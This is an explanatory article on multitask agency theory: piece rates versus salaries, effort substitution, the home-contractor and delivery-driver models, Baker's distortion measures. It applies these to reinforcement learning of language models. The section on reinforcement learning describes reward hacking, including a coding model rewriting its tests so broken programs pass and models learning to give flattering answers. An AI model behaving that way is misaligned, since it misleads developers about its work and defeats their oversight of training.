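# Weak incentives as a defense against gaming: multitask agency theory and AI training

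## What are high-powered and low-powered incentives, and what counts as gaming?

An incentive is high-powered when a person's pay rises and falls steeply with some measured result, and low-powered when pay moves little with the result or not at all. The terms come up in agency theory, which studies what happens when one party does work for another. Around 1990, Bengt Holmström, Paul Milgrom and George Baker began a branch of the field, multitask agency theory, that tries to explain why organizations so often choose weak incentives on purpose. Its explanation is that strongly rewarding the duties an employer can measure draws effort away from the duties it can't. AI developers have a similar problem, because they train their systems on scores that stand in for what they want, and the systems sometimes score well without doing the work. Whether weak incentives could help there, as they seem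 to in firms, is an open question.

### Piece rates and salaries

In agency theory, the principal is the party that wants work done, and the agent is the party that does it and chooses how. Examples include an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a company's board and its chief executive. The true value of the work is whatever the principal cares about, measurable or not. Pay can rarely depend on true value directly, so it depends on a performance measure, or proxy, such as words written or units assembled. The power of an incentive is how much pay changes for each unit of the measure.

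Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention two writers at the same publication. The freelancer earns a piece rate, a set sum for each unit of output, here each word. The staff reporter earns a fixed wage. At 50 cents a word, another hundred words earn the freelancer $50 and the reporter nothing. The reporter still has some reason to write well, since an editor can promote her or let her go. The economist Oliver Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, warns against reading too much into the bare distinction between piece rates and flat rates, because salaries adjust when contracts come up for renewal and promotions follow performance.

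### The trade-off between risk and incentives

The older theory, which James Mirrlees and others worked out in the 1970s, gives the agent one task. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the result as x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is noise, meaning luck and measurement error that the agent does not control. The principal sees x but not e. A contract has to meet two conditions. The effort the principal wants must be the effort the agent finds best for herself under the contract, and the contract must leave her at least as well off as she would be elsewhere.

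Paying the agent for x gives her a reason to work, but it also makes her income depend on ε, which most people dislike. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* gives the example of a surgeon paid a bonus for results. Some patients do badly through bad luck, so the surgeon will want extra money for carrying the risk. The principal has to pay it, because otherwise the agent will work for somebody else.

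The trade-off has a simple formula if pay is a straight line, f + αx, with a fixed part f and a piece rate α. Suppose that each unit of output is worth 1 to the principal and that effort costs the agent ½ce², so that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. She works until the cost of one more unit equals the piece rate, which gives e = α/c. Under the assumptions that Holmstrom and Milgrom use (normally distributed noise and a constant degree of risk aversion r), the risk costs her ½rα²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. What the two parties have to share is then

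e − ½ce² − ½rα²σ².

The fixed part f drops out, since it only divides the total between them. Putting α/c in place of e and maximizing gives the best piece rate:

α = 1 / (1 + rcσ²).

Suppose a worker on the full rate of $1 a unit makes 100 units a day through her own effort. The effort costs her the equivalent of $50 a day, and she would give up another $50 a day to avoid swings in her pay. Both costs grow with the square of the rate.

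| Piece rate | Units due to effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Left to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.25 | 25 | $3.13 | $3.13 | $18.75 |
| $0.50 | 50 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |
| $0.75 | 75 | $28.13 | $28.13 | $18.75 |
| $1.00 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 |

Half the full rate is best here, and the full rate is no better than paying nothing for output. The zeros in the top row make a flat wage look worse than it is, because Holmström assumes that effort becomes a burden only beyond some base level, so a worker on a flat wage still does something. If the measure improves so that she would give up only $5 to avoid the swings at the full rate, the best rate rises to about 91 cents.

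If the agent doesn't mind risk at all, the formula gives α = 1. The principal in effect rents her the job for a fixed fee and lets her keep everything she produces. Strong piece rates are unnecessary in the unusual case where bad luck can never push output below a known floor if the agent works properly. Any result under the floor then proves that she slacked, so a flat wage with a harsh enough penalty for such results gets full effort at no risk to her.

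The same theory has a rule for choosing measures, the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell each published in 1979. An additional measure is worth using in the contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing measures don't. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thieves take, the size of the loss is no evidence about the precautions. The customer should therefore pay a fixed deductible for any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss, however large. An informative measure is worth using however noisy it is, but noise lowers the weight it should get.

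So in the one-task theory, the reason to keep incentives weak is that measured output is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. Where output is easy to measure, the theory predicts strong incentives.

### Why are incentives inside firms so weak?

Firms don't behave that way. Holmstrom and Milgrom call it a puzzle that employment contracts so often specify fixed wages and that incentives inside firms are so weak compared with those of the market. They point to chains in which franchisees, who own their outlets, have strong incentives to perform while the managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay, even though sales are equally easy to count in both. George Baker conceded that agency theory's ability to predict who gets incentive pay "has not been very impressive". *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast 1999) reviewed the evidence and found considerable support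 for the claim that workers respond to performance pay, but less for the claim that firms write the contracts that theory predicts. So the one-task theory seems weaker in its account of what firms should want than in its assumption that workers respond to money.

The vocabulary of high-powered and low-powered incentives owes much to Williamson, who had drawn the contrast between firms and markets earlier. He calls an incentive high-powered, or strong, when the agent keeps the net revenue that her efforts influence, as the owner of a small business does. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) says that markets combine strong incentives with little administrative control between firms, while hierarchies combine weak incentives with a boss who can give orders and settle disputes.

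In his 1985 book, Williamson considers whether a firm can buy a supplier and preserve its high-powered incentives. A manufacturer might keep the former owner on as manager and promise him the division's net receipts so that he will work as hard as before. But he no longer owns the machines, so he can raise this year's receipts by running them hard and skipping maintenance, and leave the damage to a successor. The manufacturer may also be tempted to shrink his receipts, since it now controls the accounts and can lower the internal price of his product or charge more overhead to his division. Paying him a salary and auditing the division periodically removes most of the reason for either abuse, but also weakens his motivation to work hard.

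New England manufacturers around 1900 tried something close to this experiment, in a system called inside contracting. The company supplied floor space, machines and materials, and a contractor inside the plant hired his own workers and earned a negotiated piece rate. By Williamson's account, the contractors neglected the equipment and regularly delayed process improvements until they had settled the terms of their next contract. In another of his cases, the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and offered Houston's oil explorers special pay to keep them, but delays and demands for equal treatment across the company undermined the offer. Within about a year, a quarter of the explorers had left.

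Williamson rightly calls these examples "merely suggestive", since he picked a handful of cases to illustrate an argument. Tenneco's trouble was also envy and bureaucracy rather than a flawed performance measure. The neglected machines are more relevant to what follows, because the contractor's output was easy to count but the machine's condition was hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom based their explanation of weak incentives on this difference in how easily the two could be measured, using a model in which the agent has more than one task.

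### Gaming

The best-known early statement of the general complaint is the management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 essay on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples is universities, which hope that professors will not neglect their teaching but reward them almost entirely for research. Holmström thinks Wells Fargo could have used the essay's warning before its managers opened phony accounts to raise their bonuses, but he also thinks the essay offers little guidance on what to do instead.

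Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute that the pattern is always folly. They argue that organizations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that under some conditions it is sensible to reward A while hoping for B. A mismatch between the reward and the hope therefore does not prove that somebody designed the reward badly, and the harm it does depends on how people respond to it.

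Gaming is the harmful response of raising the measure through actions that do not raise true value, or that lower it. It takes several forms, which call for different remedies.

Agents can move effort toward the measured tasks. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. A factory worker on piece rates can turn out more units of worse quality. Nobody has lied in either case, and an audit would find the scores and unit counts correct. The principal intended some of this shift, so it counts as gaming only where the extra measured output is worth no more than the work it displaced.

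Agents can also manipulate the record. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating. The Wells Fargo accounts are another example. Holmström saw a milder case in his first job, where he collected data from a Finnish conglomerate's factories for a planning model that would guide investment. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans the resources they thought appropriate. Audits help against this kind of gaming because there is a false entry to find.

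Agents can also game an incentive by choosing when to act or which cases to take. The inside contractors did the first when they held back their improvements until renewal. A surgeon whose bonus depends on survival rates could do the second by declining the sickest patients, which would raise her rates without treating anyone better. Her records would be accurate, so the hospital could detect this only if it knew about the patients she turned away.

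### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. It produces an answer, or a command to other software, by drawing one fragment after another. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output or action. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

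The reward can come from a second model, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. For some tasks, the reward comes instead from an automatic checker, which might compare the final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or run a program against a set of tests. Both the reward model and the checker are performance measures in the economists' sense. A reward model can be wrong about what people would prefer, and a test suite covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

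Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, and penalize the new policy for moving away from it. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. At 99 to 1, it is about 0.64. The developer sets how heavily this penalty counts against the reward.

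Reward hacking is gaming by an AI system, which gets high reward without producing the result the developer intended. If a reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, training can make answers longer and more flattering without making them more correct. A coding system with access to its own tests can literally manipulate the record by rewriting them so that a broken program passes. Selecting easy cases is usually harder for a model in training, because the developer picks the prompts.

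In AI training, the developer corresponds to the principal and the model to the agent. The analogy is loose in at least one respect. A worker can spend her pay, while the reward is only a number the algorithm uses to adjust the model, so the power of an incentive has to mean something like how far a given difference in reward moves the policy. An employer who distrusts a measure can stop paying on it and still expect a fair day's work, but a developer who drops the reward is left with the reference policy, without the skill that training was supposed to add. Could a developer deliberately weaken the training objective so that the model still learns the task but has less to gain from gaming the score?

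## Why can a fixed wage be the best contract when some of the work is easy to measure?

In the one-task theory, only risk can justify weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom found another reason by giving the agent a second task. When two tasks compete for the agent's time, the best rate of performance pay for one depends on how well the principal can measure the other, and the best rate for a perfectly measurable task is sometimes zero.

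### The model

The agent chooses a list of efforts t = (t1, …, tn), one for each task, instead of a single effort e. These efforts can be thought of as hours of attention. Their cost to the agent is C(t), and their benefit to the principal is B(t). C is strictly convex, so extra effort becomes more burdensome as she does more, and B is strictly concave, so extra effort adds less and less.

The principal doesn't see t, only a set of signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average effect of the efforts on the signals and ε is normally distributed noise. The matrix Σ describes how noisy each signal is and how the errors in different signals vary together. Some tasks may have no signal, and some signals may respond to things the principal never wanted, such as the manipulation of accounts. The signals need not include the benefit B.

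Pay is αᵀx + β, which means one rate for each signal plus a fixed sum β. This straight-line formula avoids a problem with the bonuses many firms pay for reaching a target. Holmström describes a salesperson on a monthly bonus who can watch her own total. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she pushes sales into the next month to get a head start. Under a constant rate, one more sale is always worth the same to her. In 1987 he and Milgrom proved that straight-line pay is the best contract for an agent with constant risk aversion who adjusts her effort continuously as results come in. They think the model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

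The agent's side of the bargain is worth her expected pay, minus C(t), minus a charge for risk of ½rαᵀΣα, where αᵀΣα is the variance of her pay and r her degree of risk aversion. The principal gets B(t) minus the expected pay. Adding the two gives the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½r αᵀΣα.

The fixed sum cancels out, as it did with one task. The best contract maximizes this surplus, given that the agent will choose the efforts that are best for her under α.

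### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose that a teacher divides her effort between basic skills (t1) and reasoning (t2), and that the state's test picks up only basic skills, so x = t1 + ε. Her pay can then depend on t1 alone, at a rate α1. Write C1 and C2 for the cost to her of a little more work on each task. She chooses her efforts so that

C1 = α1 and C2 = 0.

She works on basic skills until the extra pay for another hour would no longer outweigh the burden of working it, and on reasoning until another hour would start to be a burden.

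C12 is the amount by which an extra hour on one task raises the cost of an extra hour on the other. If C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and more work on basic skills makes the teacher do less on reasoning, which is called effort substitution. If C12 is negative, preparing one kind of lesson makes preparing the other easier.

If the school raises α1 slightly, the teacher spends more hours on basic skills. For each hour she adds, she has to change her hours on reasoning by −C12/C22 to keep C2 at zero. With that change, the cost of one more hour on basic skills rises by D = C11 − C12²/C22 for each hour she adds, so raising α1 by one unit adds 1/D hours on basic skills.

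Each of those hours is worth B1 to the school and costs the teacher α1, and it also loses B2·C12/C22 in reasoning. Against the net gain stands the additional risk, which grows by rσ1²α1 for each unit of α1. At the best rate the two are equal:

(B1 − α1 − B2·C12/C22) / D = rσ1²α1.

Solving for α1 gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ1²(C11 − C12²/C22)).

If the tasks are unrelated (C12 = 0), the second task drops out of the formula, leaving the one-task result. For example, when B1, B2, C11, C22 and rσ1² all equal 1, the best rate is 0.50 for unrelated tasks. It falls to 0.29 if C12 is 0.5 and rises to 0.86 if C12 is −0.5.

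Noise still accounts for part of that. Suppose C12 stays at 0.5 but the test measures basic skills perfectly, so σ1² = 0. The best rate would be 1 in the one-task theory, but here it is 0.5. If reasoning is worth twice as much to the school as basic skills (B2 = 2), the best rate is 0, so the school should pay nothing for the scores. In both cases, the rate is below 1 because the school can't measure reasoning.

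Suppose the teacher spends 12 hours a week on each task under a flat wage. An hour on basic skills is worth $40 to the school, and the test measures those skills perfectly. C12/C22 is again 0.5, so she drops half an hour of reasoning for each hour she adds to basic skills. The last two columns show the change in joint surplus compared with the flat wage.

| Pay per hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Gain if reasoning is worth $40 an hour | Gain if reasoning is worth $80 an hour |
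| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 12 | 12 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 16 | 10 | $60 | −$20 |
| $20 | 20 | 8 | $80 | −$80 |
| $30 | 24 | 6 | $60 | −$180 |
| $40 | 28 | 4 | $0 | −$320 |

In every row the teacher works at least as many hours as she would on the flat wage, and her students' scores rise with the rate. A school that looked only at scores would conclude that the $40 rate was working very well.

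If reasoning were worth $120 an hour, the formula would give a rate of −$20, so the school would pay the teacher less for better scores. But a negative rate would give the teacher a reason to lower scores, which she can usually do without effort. The best rate the school can set is then zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result as one explanation of why employers sometimes attach no pay to a reliable measure of something they want.

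When tasks are substitutes, the full rate is always too high. At that rate, the last hour of basic skills is worth just enough to justify the teacher's effort, so giving it up loses almost nothing. The half hour of reasoning that comes back is worth much more than the effort it takes, because she had no reward for teaching it. Holmström concludes that a principal can encourage a task either by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. A mix is usually best if the principal has a poor measure of the neglected task, but with no measure, the principal can only pay less for the competing work.

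The term C12 comes from the agent's costs. Reasoning and basic skills might also reinforce each other in the students, so that a good lesson in one makes the other more valuable to the school. The formula has no cross-term from B for this effect. Although the effect can change how much the school values an hour of each, it can't change how the teacher responds to pay, because she responds to her own costs.

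### The home contractor

In the last example, a fixed wage was best only because the numbers happened to cancel. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which it is always best. Their example is a homeowner who hires a contractor for remodeling. Delays are common and disruptive, and anyone can check a completion date, yet such contracts rarely reward the contractor for finishing on time.

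Let t1 be attention to things the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy, care over details and helpful advice, and let t2 be attention to finishing on time. The proposition needs three assumptions:

- The contractor's cost depends only on total attention, C(t1 + t2), so an hour moved from one task to the other costs him nothing.
- He is content to work up to some total t̄ greater than zero. The cost is at its lowest there, with C(t̄) = 0, and only work beyond t̄ is a burden.
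- Both kinds of attention are valuable, but careful work is essential: B(0, t2) = 0, however punctual he is.

The proof compares a fixed fee with a bonus or a penalty for punctuality. Under a fixed fee (α = 0), the contractor works t̄ hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the homeowner asks for the best division. The surplus is the value of that division, which is positive.

If the contract pays any bonus (α > 0), the worker earns more for an hour spent on speed than for an hour spent on care, though both take the same effort. He therefore spends all his time on speed. With no time spent on care (t1 = 0), the job is worth nothing, so the surplus is at most zero after subtracting his effort and the risk he carries.

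If the homeowner instead penalizes punctuality (α < 0), the contractor spends no time on it and works less than t̄ hours in total. The surplus is lower than if he had spent all t̄ hours on care, which the homeowner could have asked for under the fixed fee. So the fixed fee is better than either rewarding or penalizing punctuality. This result doesn't depend on the contractor disliking risk or on the completion date being a noisy measure.

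The model implies that a bonus of one cent would ruin the job, which is extreme as a description of contractors. This result depends on the assumption that the contractor can move hours freely between tasks. If switching became harder the more hours he moved, as in the teacher's case, a small bonus would do a little harm and the best rate could be above zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that commercial construction contracts often do contain clauses on timely completion. They attribute this to standardized work, which lets commercial buyers specify and check quality. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void a deadline anyway.

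The result depends on two premises that are easy to overlook. One is that the contractor does some useful work without extra pay. If he disliked every hour of work, he would do nothing for a fixed fee and would only rush for a bonus, so the homeowner would have no reason to hire him. One-task models usually leave out this unpaid work because it doesn't change the best contract when there is only one task.

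The other premise is that, within those t̄ hours, the contractor is indifferent between tasks and so does what the homeowner prefers. If he found careful work even slightly more tiresome than fast work, and could still swap hours freely, he would neglect the careful work even under a fixed fee. The two-task formula doesn't assume indifference, but it does assume that he puts some unpaid effort into the unmeasured task. Both premises are plausible for many workers, but whether anything like them holds for an AI model in training is a separate question.

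The contractor would also be indifferent between punctuality and care if an hour spent on either earned him the same amount. The homeowner could arrange this if she had some measure of care, even a poor one, and he would again be willing to divide his time as she asked. But because that measure is noisy, a high rate for care would make his pay risky, so she would have to keep both rates equally low.

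### Employee or independent contractor?

Measurement problems can make fixed pay sensible for employees, yet many independent contractors who do similar work have strong incentives. Proposition 2 explains the difference by who owns the equipment.

A driver can spend her day on deliveries, which bring in receipts B(t1), or on looking after the van, which preserves its value V(t2). Deliveries can be measured with some noise. Nobody can measure the change in the van's value well enough to put it in a contract, and the van's owner gains or loses by that change. We again assume that the driver will work up to t̄ hours without extra pay, and also that t̄ hours divided between the two tasks are worth at least as much, after costs, as any amount of work on one task alone.

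If the company owns the van, any commission on deliveries makes the driver stop looking after it. The company does at least as well by paying a fixed wage and asking her to divide her time. If the driver owns the van and earns no commission, she spends all her time looking after it, because she gains only from the van's value. She therefore needs a strong incentive to deliver, and the commission rate α is above zero whenever independent contracting is the better arrangement.

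The better arrangement depends on risk. The owner-driver bears the noise in her receipts and the swings in the van's value, while an employee on a fixed wage bears neither. Without noise, the owner-driver could keep everything she earned and would make all the right choices, so contracting would be best. As noise or her dislike of risk increases, the surplus from contracting falls without limit while the surplus from employment stays the same, so beyond some point employment is better.

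The inside contractors of New England were paid piece rates but used the company's machines, a combination that does badly in this model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation requires only that some assets be hard to value, whereas the dominant explanations at the time relied on assets specialized to a particular trading partner. If costs are less extreme than C(t1 + t2), the employee's commission may be above zero, but it remains below the independent contractor's.

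### Manipulation in place of noise

So far, one drawback of strong incentives has been the risk they put on the agent. In a footnote to their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that one could remove this risk from the model by replacing random error in the measure with deliberate manipulation, and choose the cost of manipulation so that exactly the same incentives are best.

The one-task model is enough to show it. Let the measure be x = e + m, where m is manipulation that raises the measure and creates no value, and let manipulation cost the agent m²/2k. A large k means that manipulation is cheap. There is no noise, and the agent doesn't mind risk. She manipulates until another unit costs her as much as it earns, which gives m = kα and a cost to her of ½kα². The principal has to cover that cost, so the surplus is

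e − ½ce² − ½kα².

This is the one-task surplus with k in place of rσ², so the best rate is 1/(1 + ck). Because the rate falls as k rises, pay should depend less on the measure when the measure is easier to manipulate. With c = 1, the best rate is one half if k is 1 and one tenth if k is 9.

Holmström interprets the opening of phony accounts at Wells Fargo as a second activity that raised measured sales. He cites an estimate that the accounts earned the bank only $2.6 million, against $185 million in penalties and far greater harm to its reputation. The footnote broadens the theory because it means weak incentives can be right even when nobody dislikes risk and the measure has no random error. Baker, working on a similar idea, later developed a way to quantify how far a performance measure departs from true value.

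### Separate jobs

An agent with a weak incentive for a measurable task does less of it. A principal who employs two people may be able to avoid this loss. Holmström's example is a job that mixes routine work, which is easy to measure, with innovation, which isn't. If one person does both, the firm has to keep the incentive for routine work low. If the firm assigns the tasks to different people, it can give a strong incentive for routine work and a weak one for innovation, because the routine worker has no innovation to neglect.

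Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version with two identical workers and many small tasks, and find that the workers should not share any task. Paying a worker for a task makes her income vary with the noise in its measurement, and if two workers shared the task, both would bear that risk.

They also find that one worker should take all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. Within a job, an hour has to earn the same on every task, or the worker will abandon the tasks that pay less. A single rate therefore applies to the whole job, and the cost of risk is proportional to the square of that rate times the total noise in the job's measures. Suppose there are four tasks, two with a noise variance of 1 and two with a variance of 9. If both workers have a rate of 1, the squared rate times the noise, added up over both jobs, is 20 however the firm pairs the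 tasks. Now raise one worker's rate to 1.2 and lower the other's to 0.8. If each job mixes an easy task with a hard one, the total rises slightly, to 20.8. If the worker with the higher rate has both easy tasks, the total falls to 14.4. When effort is proportional to the rate, the two workers still supply the same total effort with these unequal rates, but their combined burden is about 4% greater.

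So the firm should treat identical workers differently, giving the one with the hard-to-measure tasks weaker incentive pay and a less strenuous job. Holmström mentions the economist Derek Neal's proposal to apply this in schools by having teachers who specialize in social and other soft skills teach them, without being held accountable for narrow test results.

Many tasks can't be split between workers. The person who makes a part controls both how fast and how well it is made, so rearranging jobs can't stop her from trading quality for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed" by assuming that tasks can be grouped in any way. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, which would be a reason to give them to the same person.

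### Limits on outside activities

An employer can also make the neglected work more attractive by banning activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls but would struggle to enforce a limit of 2% of working hours.

Suppose a worker's time is worth $50 an hour to her firm, and she has a side business that would earn her 80h − 10h² dollars a week if she spent h working hours on it. On a fixed wage, she would work on it until another hour added nothing, so she would spend 4 hours and earn $160. The firm would lose $200 of work. Since the firm loses more than she gains, both can be better off if it bans the side business and raises her wage to compensate. Now suppose she also earns a commission of $40 for each hour's worth of work she does for the firm. She stops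 when another hour on the side business would earn her less than $40, so she spends 2 hours on it and earns $120, while the firm loses $100 of work. Allowing the side business is now better for the two of them together, and the firm can offer a lower wage in return for that freedom. The ban stops being worthwhile once the commission reaches $20.

In general, the stronger the incentive, the more freedom the agent should have. A salesperson on commission can run personal errands during the day because the commission gives her a reason to return to work, but a bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no such reason. The model also implies that people who work from home should have more of their pay tied to performance.

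An employer may need to ban the more profitable of two outside activities, even if it is more profitable at any given number of hours, because the worker would spend too long on it. When performance measures are noisier, the employer should tie pay to them less strongly and therefore ban more activities. Holmström therefore defends bureaucratic rules as "part of the solution to complicated incentive problems" rather than a disease of organizations. He is right about the rules the model describes, but the model does not justify banning harmless activities.

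### Incentives as a system

In *The Firm as an Incentive System*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) combine these results and argue that strong incentives, worker ownership of assets and freedom from direct control are complementary, meaning each is worth more when the others are present. They expect the three to rise and fall together across jobs, and apply the idea mainly to sales forces. Holmström's lecture describes the two arrangements that result.

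| | Employee | Independent sales agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for sales | Fixed wage | High commission |
| Long-term returns from customers | Belong to the firm | Belong to the agent |
| Selling other firms' products | Forbidden | Allowed |

Mixing terms from different columns causes trouble. An employee with a high commission has little reason to look after customers whose future business belongs to the firm. Switching her to a fixed wage removes her reason to neglect them, but if she may sell for anyone, she will spend her time on whichever manufacturer pays commission. An employer who wants a fixed wage to work therefore has to adopt the other terms in the left-hand column too.

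Holmström had made the opposite mistake in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate. He proposed charging its factories for the money they borrowed from headquarters, at a price set partly by a market-like process. The proposal failed, and he now considers attempts to bring the market inside the firm "generally misguided". His plan would have given the factories one part of the contracting system, a market price, without the ownership and independence that go with it.

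## What makes a performance measure distorting, and why can noise matter less?

Most performance measures respond a little to every part of a job, but not in the proportions that matter to the principal. A test that measures basic skills and misses reasoning entirely is an extreme case. Baker worked out what such a measure is worth, in 1992 for an agent with one kind of effort and in 2002 for an agent with several tasks. In both models, a good measure rises when the agent does something valuable. A measure can fail to do this and still track true value closely.

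### Effort on the wrong days

Baker's 1992 article, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, removes risk from the problem by making the agent risk-neutral. She cares only about her average pay, so random swings in the measure don't matter to her. Effort e costs her the equivalent of ½e² in pay. Each unit of effort adds V to true value and P to the measure. V and P vary with the day's circumstances, and each averages 1 over the year. The agent agrees to a piece rate b in advance, then sees each day's V and P before deciding how hard to work.

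She stops when another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which gives e = bP. She therefore works hardest on the days when effort does most for the measure, while the principal would like her to work hardest when it does most for value. The average surplus is b·E[VP] − ½b²·E[P²], where E[ ] is the average over all days, and it is largest at b = E[VP]/E[P²]. If σV and σP are the standard deviations of V and P, and ρ is the correlation between them, this becomes

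b* = (ρσVσP + 1) / (σP² + 1).

Suppose a technician's effort is worth 2 on half of all days and nothing on the other half, so σV = 1. If the measure responds identically on the same days (ρ = 1), the best rate is 1 and she works exactly when she should. If it responds just as strongly but on days unrelated to value (ρ = 0), the best rate is 0.5. Even at that rate, she and the principal get only a quarter of the surplus they could have had, because half of her effort falls on worthless days. If the measure responds only on the worthless days (ρ = −1), the best rate is zero.

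A cruder measure that rises by 1 for each unit of effort on any day would get them half of the attainable surplus. It gives the technician no reason to favor either the valuable days or the others.

The technician in these examples falsifies nothing. She games the measure by choosing when to act, as the New England contractors did.

### Correlation is the wrong test

V and P are marginal effects, the changes caused by one more unit of effort. An employer choosing a measure is more likely to look at levels and ask whether the measure is high when true value is high. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, shows how this can mislead, using a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. Both rise in booms and fall in recessions, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones, so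 a manager whose bonus is based on earnings has no incentive to take long-run actions.

A distorting measure can correlate almost perfectly with true value. Suppose the business cycle moves both earnings and true value with a standard deviation of $100 million, and long-run decisions, which earnings miss, move true value with a standard deviation of $10 million. The correlation between earnings and value is then about 0.995, yet a bonus on earnings does nothing to improve those decisions. Conversely, a measure with a lot of random error of its own may correlate only weakly with value and still reward all the right actions.

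A performance measure's correlation with the true goal may not last once a bonus is tied to the measure, because the bonus changes what people do. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* uses changes in this correlation to detect distortion.

### Distortion as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any performance measure with two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) credits the basic model to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, who published it in 1994.

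For example, according to Gibbons, Sears auto-repair shops paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work, and California officials prepared to close the business statewide. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

In a simple example, a mechanic's job has two parts, good repair work (a1) and honest advice (a2). Zero on either part is what she would do on a fixed wage, so a negative a2 means she goes out of her way to mislead customers. Both parts are equally valuable, so true value is a1 + a2. Honest advice loses the shop some profitable repairs, so measured profit is, say, a1 − 0.5a2.

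The general model collects these coefficients into two lists, v = (1, 1) for value and p = (1, −0.5) for the measure. True value is v·a, which means v1a1 + v2a2, and the measure is p·a plus noise with variance σ². Effort costs the mechanic ½|a|², where |a|² = a1² + a2². If she earns b for each unit of the measure, she chooses a = bp. After subtracting her effort and the cost of risk, the surplus is

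S(b) = b(v·p) − ½b²(|p|² + rσ²),

and the best rate is

b* = v·p / (|p|² + rσ²).

The result is easier to see if v and p are drawn as arrows from the same point, with an angle θ between them. If the principal could dictate the mechanic's actions, he would choose a = v, for a surplus of ½|v|². Any other a reduces the surplus by half the squared distance between a and v. With a single measure, he can only move her along the line of p, and b determines how far she goes. Without noise or risk aversion, he therefore does best by moving her to the point on the line closest to v. That point is |v|cos θ from the start, and the surplus there is cos²θ times the surplus at a = v.

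Small angles do little harm. At 10 degrees the share is 97%, at 30 degrees 75%, and at 60 degrees only 25%. Here are some measures for the mechanic's job:

| Response to repair and advice (p) | Cost of noise (rσ²) | Angle | Best rate | Share of attainable surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| (1, −0.5) | 0 | 72° | 0.4 | 10% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0° | 0.5 | 50% |
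| (1, 0) | 1 | 45° | 0.5 | 25% |

The measure in the second row doesn't include advice, but the best rate is still 1. In this model, extra repair work doesn't make advice more tiring to give, so strong pay for repairs doesn't reduce advice. Gibbons points out that the model leaves out tasks that compete for the agent's attention.

The best rate depends on the measure's units as well as its quality, so a low rate doesn't always indicate a bad measure. If the shop counted profits in half-dollars, every entry in p would double and the best rate would halve, but the mechanic would behave the same way. Gibbons separates the two influences by writing the noise-free rate as (|v|/|p|)cos θ, where |v|/|p| is scale and cos θ is alignment.

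### Too strong an incentive

S(b) is a parabola. It starts at zero, peaks at b* and returns to zero at 2b*. For the mechanic's distorted measure, without noise, it looks like this:

| Rate | Measured profit | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
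| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

Measured profit rises all the way down the table, so the shop can't tell from it when the rate is too high. True value also keeps rising in this example, because better repairs outweigh worse advice. But the shop has to compensate the mechanic for her effort, including the effort she spends misleading customers. Beyond a rate of 0.8, that compensation is so large that the shop would do better with a fixed wage.

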